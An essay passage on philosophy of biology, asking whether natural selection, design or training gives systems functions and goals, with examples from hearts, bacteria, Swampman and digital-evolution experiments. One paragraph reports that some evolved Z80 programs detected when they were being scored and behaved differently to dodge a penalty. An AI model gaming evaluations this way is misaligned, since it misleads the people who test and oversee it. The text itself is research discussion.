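The phrase "Darwinian machine" can mean something that selection built, like the bacterium, or something that runs a process of selection. William Calvin (1987) meant the second in *The brain as a Darwin Machine*. According to *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism*, he seems to have modelled the term on "Turing machine" and applied it mainly to a conjectured ability of the cerebral cortex to generate sequences. Roughly, a brain planning a throw would produce many candidate sequences of movements, then copy and vary the better ones before the arm moves. Others soon used the term more broadly. The psychologist Henry Plotkin put it in the title of *Darwin Machines and the Nature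 of Knowledge* (1994), which treats learning as a further process of variation and selection.

Calvin's theory is speculative, but selection certainly occurs in the immune system. Antibody-producing cells vary, and those whose antibodies bind to a pathogen multiply.

This section is about systems that selection built, such as bacteria, whether or not they run selection themselves. A computer that engineers built can also run selection, for example to breed better shapes for a radio antenna. If selection confers purposes, it confers them on the things it sorts, in this case the antennas, so the computer doesn't acquire a purpose merely by running selection.

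### The heart's pumping and its noise

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but hardly anyone would say that making it is what hearts are for. The philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference in *Functions* (1973), an article that Peter Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, credits with redirecting the whole debate. As *Functional explanation* sets out Wright's analysis, a part has the function of doing F if two things are true:

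1. The part is there because it does F.
2. F is a consequence of the part's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions. We have hearts because they pump blood, and our blood circulates because we have hearts. The thumping noise meets only the second, since hearts make the noise, but it isn't why we have them.

Wright's conditions are too broad, though. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying poisonous gas but passes out from the gas before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the break, so on Wright's analysis the break would have the function of releasing gas.

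Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) offers an account that excludes the break. As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, summarises it, a part can have a function because it is a copy of earlier parts that did the same thing, and because it exists partly as a result of their doing it. For a heart, the account goes like this:

1. Earlier hearts pumped blood.
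2. They could do this partly because of features such as their valves.
3. Pumping helped the animals that had them to survive and leave offspring, which inherited genes for hearts with those features.
4. So this heart exists partly because earlier hearts pumped.

Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, and today's hearts inherited it. But the noise didn't help animals leave offspring, so it fails the third step. The break in the hose fails the first step because it isn't a copy of an earlier break. The heart's selected function is the effect that passes all four steps.

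One objection is that William Harvey, who discovered what the heart does in the 1600s, can't have meant anything about natural selection, because Darwin's theory came more than two centuries later. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Her definition is like the chemist's statement that gold is the element with atomic number 79. People could recognise gold before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and Harvey could recognise the heart's function without knowing what made it a function.

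### Hearts that can't pump

A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. We can therefore say that it has failed, which Millikan considers the main advantage of defining function by history. She compares her view with that of the philosopher Robert Cummins, who identifies a part's function with what it can contribute to a larger system. On his account, clouds arguably have the function of making rain in the cycle that keeps the soil moist. Millikan agrees that clouds function *as* rain-makers in that cycle but denies that they have any purpose, so on her view a cloud that never rains isn't defective.

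A system can usually fail at what it was selected to do. Most sperm never reach an egg, yet their tails are for reaching one, because only the sperm that did so led to more sperm. Someone who applied the behavioural tests to a sample of ordinary sperm would not identify this goal.

Rule 30 can't fail in this way. If a memory fault turns one of its cells from black to white, the computer has malfunctioned, and this may matter to someone who wanted random numbers. But earlier cells weren't copied because of any effect they had, so there is nothing the white cell should have done apart from what people wanted. The same is true of the damaged glider that froze into a ring, which obeys Conway's rule like any other pattern, although we may think of it as broken.

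An assigned purpose also allows for error, because a thermostat wired backwards fails to do what its owner wants. Selection adds a standard that nobody has to set, and by that standard some animals' hearts were failing before there were any people.

Millikan also specifies which kind of history matters, which Wolfram left vague. The bacterium's receptor is a copy of earlier receptors, and what those receptors did led to more copies. Wolfram's rock has a long past, but not one of this kind. An alien's organs could have this kind of history even if we shared no history with the alien and had no idea what the organs were for.

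### Goose bumps, hard rocks and clay

When we are cold, small muscles in our skin pull our hairs upright. In our furry ancestors this trapped a layer of warm air, but it does almost nothing to warm us. On a simple reading of Millikan's definition, the muscles still have the function of keeping us warm, even though they never perform it.

In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is whatever effect has recently led selection to keep it in the population. A trait that nothing has maintained for a long time would therefore have lost its function. This account sensibly gives the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone used to grip bamboo, the function of gripping, whatever the wrist bones of the panda's ancestors were for. However, "recent" has no exact meaning, so in some generations it will be unclear whether a trait still has its old function. That seems tolerable, since most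 biological changes are gradual.

Rocks are a more serious test. The pebbles left on an old beach are mostly hard because waves have ground down the soft ones, but it seems absurd to say that the purpose of their hardness is to protect them. Millikan's definition excludes the pebbles because they last without being copied.

Crystals come closer, because a growing crystal repeats its own pattern and a fragment of it can start another. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals may once have evolved, passing on irregularities as they grew and broke. Suppose one irregularity makes a crystal snap more easily, so that it seeds more crystals with the same irregularity. The irregularity would then exist because earlier copies of it made crystals snap, and by Millikan's definition that would be its function. The philosopher Mark Bedau used clay crystals in 1991 to argue that selection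 alone isn't enough to give something a purpose, since snapping does a crystal no good. A defender of selected functions can accept that the clay has them, but must then admit that selected functions can exist where nobody would speak of an aim. A rival account starts from self-maintenance, the activity by which a living thing keeps itself going.

### A man made by lightning

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, the Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to work on his articles. Davidson argued that the Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before, and that his words mean nothing, because he never learned them.

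Millikan discusses a similar double and concludes, as her theory requires, that pumping is not the function of the thing in its chest, because that thing is not a copy of anything. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either.

To many people this looks like a refutation. Millikan answers that the double has the marks of purpose without having purposes, just as fool's gold has the marks of gold without being gold. Nothing nearly as complicated as a person has ever come together by accident, so in our world those marks are reliable evidence of purpose. But they don't make something purposeful, any more than turning litmus paper red makes something an acid. She adds that imaginary cases are the wrong way to test a definition of this kind.

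The reply is reasonable for the heart, although it has odd results. If the Swampman later had a daughter in the ordinary way, her heart would be a copy of his and exist partly because his had pumped blood. Her heart would therefore have a function that his lacked, even if a surgeon could find no difference between them.

It works less well for goals. Suppose the Swampman comes out of the swamp with a dry throat and heads for the tap. If the water is off, he tries the neighbour's house. He has the same brain activity as a thirsty Davidson would have had, and presumably the same discomfort. It is hard to believe that his lack of ancestors means he doesn't want a drink. Whether something is gold may depend on facts hidden from ordinary observers, but those are facts about what the metal is like now. The Swampman differs from Davidson only in his past. So either having a goal of one's own is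 an unusual property that depends on the past, or it doesn't require a selected function. The second seems more likely, and it also fits the copy of Wolfram's box of minds that formed by chance.

### A coin machine in Panama

Selection might still be one way for a system to get goals, even if it isn't the only one. Dennett defends a version of this in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), which starts with a drinks machine containing a device that accepts American quarters and rejects other objects. If the device accepts a metal slug, we say it has made a mistake, because the machine's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

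In Dennett's example, someone then ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 came from American mints, on the same blanks as American quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been an error in the United States, but in Panama it is correct and accepting a quarter is the error, although nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett says that this change in what counts as correct depends on selection. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picked the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts already counts as a success. If the device arrived by accident, accepting its first quarter-balboa is neither a success nor an error until someone puts the device to use.

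Few people would object to this for a drinks machine. Jerry Fodor told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant because an artefact's states are about things only in a derived way, through the people who use it. Fodor and Searle hold that human thoughts have original meaning. On their view, when Jones thinks he sees a horse, that is what he thinks, regardless of what anyone uses him for.

Dennett replies with a story. You want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a robot to look after it until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival robots that have similar missions. Because you will be unconscious, it has to form its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for you. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, organisms are survival machines that evolution has built around their genes, as you built the robot around your capsule.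 So if being an artefact were enough to make all the robot's aims derived, ours would be derived too. Dennett concludes that our aims are real and derived in the same way as the robot's.

This is a strong argument against anyone who says that a machine can't have aims of its own because they came from somewhere else, since ours did too. But the two cases differ, as Dennett acknowledges. You wanted to survive before you built the robot, so there was an aim for it to take over, whereas natural selection doesn't want or represent anything. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* compares natural selection with Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett takes natural selection to be the original source of all purposes, though a blind one. One could just as well say that before there were organisms there was no aim to derive anything from,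 and that the first aims were theirs.

### Flies, pellets and false sugar

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argues that functions depend on what we value and are not discovered in nature. On his view, we discover only that hearts cause blood to move, and we call this their function because we value life. If we valued praising God with thumping noises above everything else, we would say that the heart's function was to thump.

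Searle is right that selection doesn't make anything good. Even so, people who valued hearts for their thumping would have to admit that earlier hearts led to later ones by moving blood. That causal claim is true or false whatever anyone values. Searle's objection removes only the suggestion that a heart *ought* to pump. "This heart is malfunctioning" then means that it lacks the effect for which selection favoured hearts. Whether that is bad, and for whom, is a further question.

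Selection also leaves some functions unsettled. A frog flicks its tongue at flies, but it will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. This is a mistake if the function of the frog's visual system is to detect flies, but not if the function is to detect small dark moving things. Nearly all the small dark moving things near the frog's ancestors were flies or similar food, so both descriptions fit the history of selection. Fodor thought this showed that evolution can't give thoughts a definite meaning. Dennett concluded instead that there is no definite meaning to find, in frogs or in people.

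Our bacterium raises the same problem. The biochemist Julius Adler found in the 1960s that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can barely use as food. We can call this an error if its goal is to find food, or a success if its goal is to follow molecules of a certain shape.

The two readings aren't equally good explanations, however. A bacterium that followed these molecules where they were never food would have gained nothing. The receptor spread because it helped bacteria find food, which it did by detecting the molecule. So selection rules out many candidate goals, including those like "obey rule 30" that fit any behaviour. But sometimes several steps in one causal chain remain as candidates, and we then have to choose which to call the function.

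### Does the whole organism have one goal?

In the examples so far, selection has given functions to parts, such as hearts and receptors, but a goal belongs to a whole animal. The philosopher Samir Okasha, who examined the step from functions to goals in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that biologists often take this step without comment. When asked why worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, they may say that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha says that the bee doesn't really want anything and is following its hormonal impulses. The biologists have restated the behaviour's function as if it were the bee's goal.

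He thinks this is legitimate when the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contributed to its own fitness. When they didn't, it is misleading to talk about the animal's goal. For example, some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy the sperm that carry a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, which doesn't benefit them. But all their working sperm carry that X chromosome, instead of about half, so the genes responsible can spread. That explains why the flies kill their own sperm, even though doing so achieves nothing for the flies.

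Another of Okasha's examples is an ant infected by a parasite called the lancet liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. If we watched only the ant, we would conclude that it reliably pursued the goal of reaching the top. We know from the history of selection that the climbing serves the fluke.

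The formal tests needed an observer to decide where one system ended and another began. Selected functions give us a reason to draw that line around the parts whose functions serve the same end. The line roughly follows the skin of a healthy ant, but in an infected ant the climbing belongs to the fluke's system, because it serves the fluke's end.

In a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert Wilson objects that people can be quite disunified, wanting incompatible things, and still be agents. If unity comes in degrees, he argues, it is less clear when we have to stop talking about an organism's goals and start talking about those of its genes. In some plants, for example, mitochondrial genes, which are passed on through seeds but not pollen, make the plant male-sterile. Okasha says that male sterility is not the plant's goal. Wilson replies that we could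 still describe the plant as tolerating it.

Wilson's reply shows how easily this sort of description can be stretched, which is a reason to be suspicious of it, though it may still be very useful. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) argues that people solve problems more easily when they frame them in terms of agents with goals, and that biologists who think this way notice patterns they would otherwise miss. That is evidence about how biologists think, but the fruit fly and the ant are better evidence that unity of purpose is a real feature of organisms, because the description fails where the theory of selection predicts it should.

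Okasha also distinguishes attributing goals to the products of selection from attributing them to the process. An organism may have unity of purpose, but it doesn't follow that evolution is trying to produce anything. Wilson reports that Okasha finds the second kind of talk much more likely to cause confusion. Dennett's "Mother Nature" is an example of it, though he warns readers that she has no foresight.

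### Can design or training replace selection?

Millikan allows artefacts to have functions in a second way. If a device has the function of doing something, and normally does it by producing another item, that item gets a derived function. On her view, human intentions have functions, so a can opener gets its function from the intention of whoever made it. It has this function even if it was defective when made and can't open a can. Artefacts can also have a history of copying, since manufacturers keep making the models that open cans and drop the ones that don't.

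By this standard, a thermostat and Shannon's chess program both have functions they can fail to perform. But the thermostat's function is just the purpose people assigned to it. If being selected by a customer were enough to give a machine a goal of its own, the drinks machine in Panama would have one.

Training looks more promising, because nobody designs the result in detail. Fred Dretske, another philosopher whom Dennett discusses, thought that an artefact couldn't have functions of its own when it was first made but might acquire them by learning. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which training ends and mistakes start to count as real ones. Dennett added that learning has no special power, because if it can give a system its own functions within one lifetime, selection among the system's ancestors should be able to do so too.

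We couldn't tell from the behaviour of the program that learned to go right whether its training had rewarded reaching the cheese or reaching the right-hand square. If we know that only reaching the cheese was rewarded, then we know the program tends to go right because doing so led to cheese. Getting cheese is therefore the function of that tendency, and the program fails if it still goes right after we move the cheese. This doesn't show that the program has cheese as a goal, because it may contain nothing that would distinguish cheese from an empty square.

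It is unclear whether training a neural network counts as selection. A population of bacteria contains many variants, and the successful ones leave copies. Training usually involves a single network, with no variants leaving offspring, and a program repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that improves its score. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed that a part can also get a function by lasting while competing parts disappear, as happens with connections between brain cells. That would bring at least some kinds of learning closer to evolution, but it would also give functions to hard pebbles, which outlast softer ones. Garson excludes the pebbles by requiring that the parts compete within a population, where one part's survival affects another's chances. A trained network's numbers affect one another, but it is unclear whether they compete in the way Garson requires.

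I doubt that it matters much how we classify training. The bacterium's receptor was interesting because its effects explain why it exists, and the same is true of a trained network's tendencies. A person chose the score, but Dennett's robot shows that an aim isn't any less a system's own just because it came from outside. The more important question is whether having a function of this kind, from evolution or from training, amounts to wanting anything.

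### The kidneys and the thirst

Wright noticed that a behaviour's function can differ from its goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and experiments with artificial lights can show that they do this to keep the brightness around them steady. Wright thought that the function of this movement was to secure oxygen. Okasha corrects this, saying that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either account, the benefit that explains the movement is different from its goal of steady brightness.

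As Dennett accepts, people's goals can also differ from their genes' "interests." Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception want sex without conceiving. If our goals were simply the functions our traits were selected for, these couples would be mistaken about what they want.

Psychologists can test whether an animal's action is goal-directed without knowing how the animal evolved. In one experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to stop valuing that food. If the rat keeps pressing, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson classes the pressing as a habit. If it stops, the pressing meets one of his two requirements for a goal-directed action. The other is that the rat can learn when a different action has started to produce the food, which Okasha thinks is too strict.

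As the woman in the locked room becomes dehydrated, her kidneys retain more water and she begins to feel thirsty. Both responses exist because they kept her ancestors from dying of dehydration, so they have much the same selected function, and both can fail. She wants water, but nobody supposes that her kidneys do.

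## Can natural selection arise inside a computer?

The bacterium has selected functions because its ancestors copied themselves with small variations, and some left more descendants than others. This process doesn't require living tissue. A program can copy itself from one part of a computer's memory to another, errors can produce variants, and limited memory can make the variants compete. So the process that produced the bacterium, rather than its material, distinguishes it from rule 30.

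When a program copies itself inside a computer, the copy is real. The same bytes are now in two places, and the second set exists because of what the first set did. This is a reply to the objection that selection in a computer is only simulated, like a simulated rainstorm that produces no water.

### A machine that copies its own plan

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He designed such a machine inside a cellular automaton whose cells each have 29 possible states. A long row of cells serves as a tape describing the machine, and an arm builds whatever the tape describes.

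Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice. It first follows the tape as instructions to build a new machine. It then copies the tape cell by cell, without interpreting it, and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another description, and so on without end. If a cell on the tape changes, the offspring inherits the change.

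Von Neumann's colleague Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that in such automata the rule is fairly simple and general, and the arrangement of the cells contains the machinery for copying. Von Neumann's design was the first to show in principle that a cellular automaton could support copying and inherited variation. It didn't demonstrate selection, because the machine had no other machines to compete with.

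### Parasites in 60,000 bytes

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. He started it with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and random errors produced variants. Because a random change almost always breaks ordinary machine code, Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions that tolerated such changes better.

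He gave the programs no score. He argued that if the simulator does the copying, it must also decide in advance what to select, so the organisms are not "free to invent their own fitness functions."

Parasites were among the programs that evolved in Tierra. A jump instruction there gives a short pattern instead of an address, and the processor searches in both directions for the nearest matching pattern. A program can write only in its own block of memory, but it can run instructions in another program's block. A program that has lost its copying code can therefore jump to a neighbour's and use it to copy itself. It also has fewer instructions to copy, so it can finish sooner.

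Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites by taking over their processor time. In the University of Delaware's Messenger, Ray compares this to a neighbour rewiring your electricity supply to the house next door while you keep paying the bill. Some of the programs that exploited parasites cooperated by passing control to one another, until a cheat appeared that took control and kept it.

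Ray wrote the ancestor and the rules of its world, but he didn't write the parasites or reward parasitism. Parasites spread because earlier parasites had copied themselves using a neighbour's code, so using that code became a selected function without anyone assigning it. But Tierra couldn't show how copying might begin, because the ancestor could already copy itself.

### Nine rewards

Avida, a later system, adds rewards for completing tasks. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers can define the tasks and decide what happens to a program that completes one. Programs still copy themselves, but those that complete a task usually get extra processor time, so they copy faster. Each new copy replaces a program nearby. Speed of replication therefore defines fitness in Avida, according to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*.

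Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how evolution produces complicated abilities. They rewarded nine logic functions, of which the hardest was EQU. It compares two strings of 32 bits and gives a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five of these operations. Here is one way to do it, with strings of four bits:

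```
                      result     function    reward
X                     1 1 0 0
Y                     1 0 1 0
A = X nand Y          0 1 1 1    NAND        x 2
B = X nand A          1 0 1 1    OR_N        x 4
C = Y nand A          1 1 0 1    OR_N        (already paid)
D = B nand C          0 1 1 0    XOR         x 16
E = D nand D          1 0 0 1    EQU         x 32
```

The last column shows how much each function multiplied a program's supply of processor time. Every step towards EQU on this route is a function that Lenski and colleagues rewarded, although programs could also reach EQU in other ways.

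Each population started with a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the experimenters withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, it still evolved in 124 of 360. But when they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations. No particular simpler function was necessary, but without rewards for any of them, selection did not favor programs that had the parts from which EQU could be built.

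In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them to do so. A mutation in its parent had removed the ability to perform NAND and cut the parent's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the EQU program, it could no longer perform EQU. Nothing in Avida anticipated that the harmful mutation would later be useful. Only two programs had it, and their line happened to produce the next mutation before it died out.

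### Copiers from random bytes

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used neither an ancestor nor rewards. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Most of their experiments used BFF, an extension of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the others do nothing when the computer reaches them.

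A single interaction works like this:

1. The computer picks two programs at random and joins them into a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It starts at the first byte and carries out the instructions in order. They can move two heads along the tape, add 1 to a byte or subtract 1 from it, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or repeat a passage.
3. It stops after reading 8,192 bytes, or earlier if the program ends.
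4. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup.

Because instructions and data share a tape, a program can overwrite itself or its partner, and no one checks whether the result is any good.

One program that arose in this way copies itself with a short loop. It moves the write head one place to the left, which at the start takes it round to the far end of the tape. It copies the byte under the read head to that place and moves the read head one place to the right. Unless the next byte is zero, it then repeats the loop. This produces a backwards copy, but the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy is exact. With six bytes per program instead of 64, the process looks like this:

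```
                   first program      second program
start              a b c c b a        0 0 0 0 0 0
after 1 copy       a b c c b a        0 0 0 0 0 a
after 2 copies     a b c c b a        0 0 0 0 b a
after 3 copies     a b c c b a        0 0 0 c b a
after 6 copies     a b c c b a        a b c c b a
```

The second program's original contents are gone. If the copier had been second, the other program would have run first and might have destroyed it. Suppose each copier meets one partner per round, comes first half the time and survives whenever it comes second. The number of copiers would then grow at first by a factor of 1.5 per round, and copiers would make up half the soup after about 30 rounds.

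A real copier is not guaranteed to take over. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one hand-written copier into a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs.

Copiers took over 40 per cent of 1,000 soups within 16,000 rounds, even though the soups weren't given a hand-written copier. Compressing a whole soup reveals a takeover, because many copies of one program take up much less space than random bytes. Copiers present from the start are far too rare to explain the 40 per cent. In 1,000 soups that ran for only 128 rounds, there were 3 takeovers, so if about one copier in five succeeds, roughly 14 of those soups contained one early on.

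Random mutation wasn't necessary either. Copiers took over about half the soups even with no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings. Once the starting bytes were chosen, the programs' own instructions determined everything else in those runs.

### Where copying failed to start

Copiers also appeared in a version of Forth, an older programming language, and in the machine code of two real processors, the Z80 and the Intel 8080. In Forth, a single byte could copy itself into the other program, and copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. On the Z80, early copiers spread across the grid, but later ones that used a more robust method usually replaced them.

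Self-copying programs never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a new place if the result is zero or less. The shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte copier, but random soups still showed almost no change after billions of runs. When they added a hand-written copier to a soup in either language, its descendants often took over quickly.

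Length may explain this, because only about one random string in 10⁶⁰ would work if all 25 bytes had to be exactly right. The researchers suspect that length is important but not the only factor. The setting also mattered, since the Forth instructions that worked well in pairs of programs produced no copiers on one long shared tape.

SUBLEQ is universal, so it can run any program that BFF can, including a copier. But universality doesn't guarantee that a copier will ever appear by itself.

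### Was the interaction necessary?

The 2024 paper concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BFF* with a program that detects individual copiers before they take over. The detector runs a candidate repeatedly beside random partners and checks how many of the candidate's 64 bytes survive. The study was a serious challenge to the earlier conclusion, but not an independent replication, because two of its five researchers had worked on the 2024 paper.

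They compared a soup with random search, using a slightly different version of BFF. These are the average numbers of programs they had to test to find one copier:

```
source of the programs                              programs tested
interactions in a soup                                  5,000,000
random bytes, all values equally likely                29,000,000
random bytes, about half of them instructions             450,000
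the same, but with the value 64 also favoured              94,000
```

The value 64 helps because it can put one head at the start of each program. In these random searches, every byte was new each time. Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only a small share of the bytes at each step, as interactions do. With the last mixture in the table, changing one byte in 200 still produced one copier per 1.9 million programs tested. With all values equally likely, even changing one byte in 50 produced only one copier per 200 million.

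So interaction isn't an especially good way to find a copier, though at these lower rates random change did better only with mixtures that people had designed. But a copier needs interaction to spread, because a program can't write over another without interacting with it. Knierim and colleagues confirmed this by cancelling interactions in which programs combined copied passages into longer or more complicated ones. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over.

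This changes the explanation of how copying began in the soup more than the explanation of selection. Whether the first copier came from a meeting or a lucky mutation, later copies exist because earlier ones copied themselves.

### A task that earns only a meeting

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a scored task to a soup of 524,288 random Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long. They divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a different polynomial to calculate. A program that got three answers right had a 100 per cent chance of being chosen for an interaction, less a small deduction for slowness. Any other program had a 30 per cent chance. In Avida, the ancestor could already copy itself, and extra processor time speeds up the copying. In this soup, correct answers only made an interaction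 more likely, and a program that couldn't copy itself gained nothing lasting from that.

Programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve the task. The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a compact copier that used only a few bytes took over, and code for the task filled the remaining space. Compact copiers also replaced the others when there was no task, because they withstood mutations better, but this took longer.

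In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. During a test, the computer put the input number in a particular storage location, which contained zero during ordinary interactions. These programs checked the location and stopped early if it wasn't zero, which avoided the deduction for slow work without interfering with their copying.

The researchers chose the polynomials and the deduction, but they didn't write the check or ask for it. The check's function came from how their scoring affected programs that already had to copy themselves.

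### Wolfram's evolved automata

Wolfram has evolved cellular automata with a much simpler procedure. In the Wolfram Institute's 2024 *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, he starts with a three-colour rule under which every pattern dies immediately. He changes one randomly chosen outcome in the rule and runs the new rule from a single coloured cell. He keeps the change only if the pattern lasts at least as long as before and eventually dies.

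This produced elaborate patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps before dying out. Many of the changes he kept made no difference by themselves, but they accumulated until one more change made the pattern last much longer.

He also searched all of the roughly 2 billion two-colour rules in which a cell responds to two neighbours on each side. The longest-lived patterns were again complicated. Since no other rules of that kind produce patterns that last as long before dying out, he concludes that the complexity comes from "computational necessity" rather than from the path evolution happened to take. On this view, a rule's history explains why we have that rule, but not why a long-lived pattern has to be complicated.

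No pattern in this experiment copies itself. A separate program changes the rule and selects which version to keep. Wolfram chose a long but finite life as the target, rather than survival itself, so the program also discards any pattern that would live forever.

In his 2025 essay, Wolfram tried many other targets, including a row with equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. One four-colour rule produced this row after about 4,000 mutations. Its early patterns were full of irregular detail, much of which later disappeared. He measured this by compressing the patterns. On average, their compressed size rose at first and then fell as the rules approached the target.

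The small mechanisms that remain amid the irregular behaviour are the trace of adaptation described earlier. He calls such behaviour "mechanoidal" and calls the way its parts work together "bulk orchestration".

A system can have a history of adaptation without a visible mechanism, though. When Wolfram selected patterns for living exactly 50 steps, most seemed to work for no obvious reason. He suggests that the requirement was too loose to eliminate irregular behaviour. He also knew which rules he had evolved, so a harder test would be to pick them out of a mixed collection without knowing in advance which they were.

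Wolfram earlier held that there is no purpose in the abstract. He now gives human civilisation a less important role, saying that the objective of any adaptive process can be seen as defining a purpose, which would include the bacterium's. He still says that a purpose needs something that is "in effect an 'observer'" to decide whether the system has achieved it. But in biology he treats reproductive success as the implicit goal, and bacteria that find no food leave fewer offspring whether or not anybody is watching. If the environment can take the observer's place, purpose no longer depends on whose framework makes it look simple, though Wolfram doesn't draw this conclusion.

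### Patterns that survive a collision

A glider in the Game of Life falls apart easily, but other cellular automata contain sturdier moving patterns. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for them in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which cells have graded values and respond to a wider neighbourhood. A search program adjusted both the rule and the starting pattern. It set a target position and measured how close the pattern came to forming a compact disc there after 50 steps. As the patterns improved, the program moved the targets further away and put obstacles in the way.

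Nine of the ten searches found at least one moving pattern that survived more than 95 per cent of the obstacle tests. Together they produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern, and 261 met that standard. Random search tried 117,000 combinations and found 20.

The patterns have no separate sensors or controller. A collision deforms them, and the same local rule that makes them move then restores their shape, often sending them in a new direction. The best ones survived layouts with up to 48 obstacles and moderate amounts of random noise, though the search had included neither. Fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them.

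This is much better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than a glider's steady course, because the patterns recover from disturbances. They hold together and keep moving, but reaching the target position that the search program scored was the experimenters' goal, not theirs. That position was never marked on the grid, so a finished pattern can't detect it and wouldn't follow it if someone moved it.

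### Scored and unscored ends

In Avida, the experimenters can make populations evolve towards a different function by editing the table of rewards, much as we can turn a thermostat's dial. Tierra and the BFF soup have no such table. Their designers did choose the language, the amount of memory and the way programs meet, and the failure with SUBLEQ shows how much these choices matter. These choices limit which programs can exist, as chemistry does for organisms, but the designers don't choose which programs to keep.

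The copying loop in BFF therefore has a selected function that nobody assigned. If having a selected function counts as having a direction, the loop is an exception to Wolfram's claim that a computing system's direction has to come from outside.

In Avida, performing EQU helped programs copy themselves only because the experimenters rewarded it. Lenski and colleagues found that 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful without that reward. Dennett's robot example suggests that a goal can belong to a program even if somebody else chose it, but EQU isn't evidence that a goal can arise without a person choosing it. Copying faster is a better candidate for such a goal, because every reward worked by helping programs do that.

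Even in the unscored soup, though, an individual copier doesn't seem to pursue copying. It runs the same loop whatever its partner contains, and if we break one instruction in the loop, it has no other way to make a copy. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that the compact copiers relied on, programs that copied themselves differently eventually replaced them. The population adapted, but no individual program switched methods. Each Lenia pattern, by contrast, can recover from a collision, although it doesn't descend from patterns that copied themselves.

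## Must something be at stake for the system itself?

If a copying program in a digital soup stops running, its bytes stay in memory until something writes over them. But a bacterium that stops taking in food runs out of energy, loses control of what passes through its membrane, and dies. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference explains why a person can want water while a thermostat doesn't want warmth. On their view, a system has motivation only if its continued existence depends on what it does.

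### A torpedo needs nothing

The philosopher Hans Jonas made this argument in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful because feedback corrects its course. Jonas answered that the torpedo carries out a purpose without having one. The cyberneticists had described a sensor connected to a steering mechanism and assumed that an animal was the same kind of thing. Jonas thought they had left out why an animal's perceptions lead to movement at all, which is that the animal needs something.

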